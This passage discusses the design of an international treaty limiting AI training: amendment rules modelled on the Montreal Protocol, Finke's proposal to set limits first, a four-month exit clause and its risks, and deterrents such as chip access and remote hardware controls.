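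The Montreal Protocol's rules for changing its requirements would also suit AI. Two thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that it already covers, and the change binds everyone, including those who voted against it. New chemicals need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under a similar rule, members of an AI treaty could lower a computation threshold by vote but would need fresh consent for a new kind of duty. This would keep the treaty from becoming shallower each year, although states that feared being outvoted might ask for a minimum threshold.

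Finke would reverse the usual order of a framework. The first treaty would limit training immediately, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out when members could safely relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This avoids a long period without restrictions, and the end date may reassure governments that fear a permanent ban. But states would have to make the deepest commitment first, which removes the main attraction of a framework for those not yet convinced.

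### The right to leave

A government that is unsure how AI will develop may accept a strict duty only if it can leave the treaty. An exit clause limits the risk of joining, because if the treaty turns out badly, the government is bound only until the notice period ends.

Finke recommends letting states leave a treaty limiting AI training on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. The figure comes from a scenario in which the leading states have all joined and are keeping to the limit, but an outsider gets enough chips for a training run of the same size and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider could start training. If the notice period were a year, the outsider might overtake the member before it could leave.

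Four months is fairly short notice. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a survey Finke cites had longer periods. Finke recognises that the figure depends on how quickly companies can build data centres, and that better monitoring of chips could give members earlier warning. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the exit clause. Under general treaty law, a member could then normally leave only with the consent of all the others. It might still argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could count as such a change.

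The scenario leaves out an outsider that already has a suitable data centre or can rent one. Such an outsider could begin training as soon as it had the software and staff, so even four months might be too long. A shorter period would help members respond, but would also weaken their promises to each other.

Easy exit is most dangerous when a state's rival is also a member. Suppose a treaty forbids unlicensed training runs above a certain size and lets members leave on four months' notice. A leading state could give notice, spend the four months preparing its data, code and engineers within the rules, and start an unlicensed run the day its duties ended. No penalty would apply because it would not have breached the treaty. Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalties in much the same way. The other members could use the notice period to try to persuade the state to stay, but they might prepare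 training runs of their own instead.

Allowing withdrawal only after extraordinary events does little to stop states from leaving, because each state usually decides for itself whether such events have occurred. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea cited American hostility when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that it has left. Under an AI treaty, a government could nearly always cite a competitor's recent advance.

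Members could deter states from leaving without forbidding it. A departing state could lose access to new chips and to members' markets, and could still face inspections of systems it had trained as a member. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chips are harder to recover, but Belfield's later phases include hardware features that could restrict their use remotely.

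Those features would give the treaty force over a state that left, but they could also deter states from joining. A government worried about depending on Washington would be reluctant to fill its data centres with chips that Washington might be able to switch off. It might accept the controls more readily if several members had to approve their use, and if the treaty limited them to chips supplied after the state joined.
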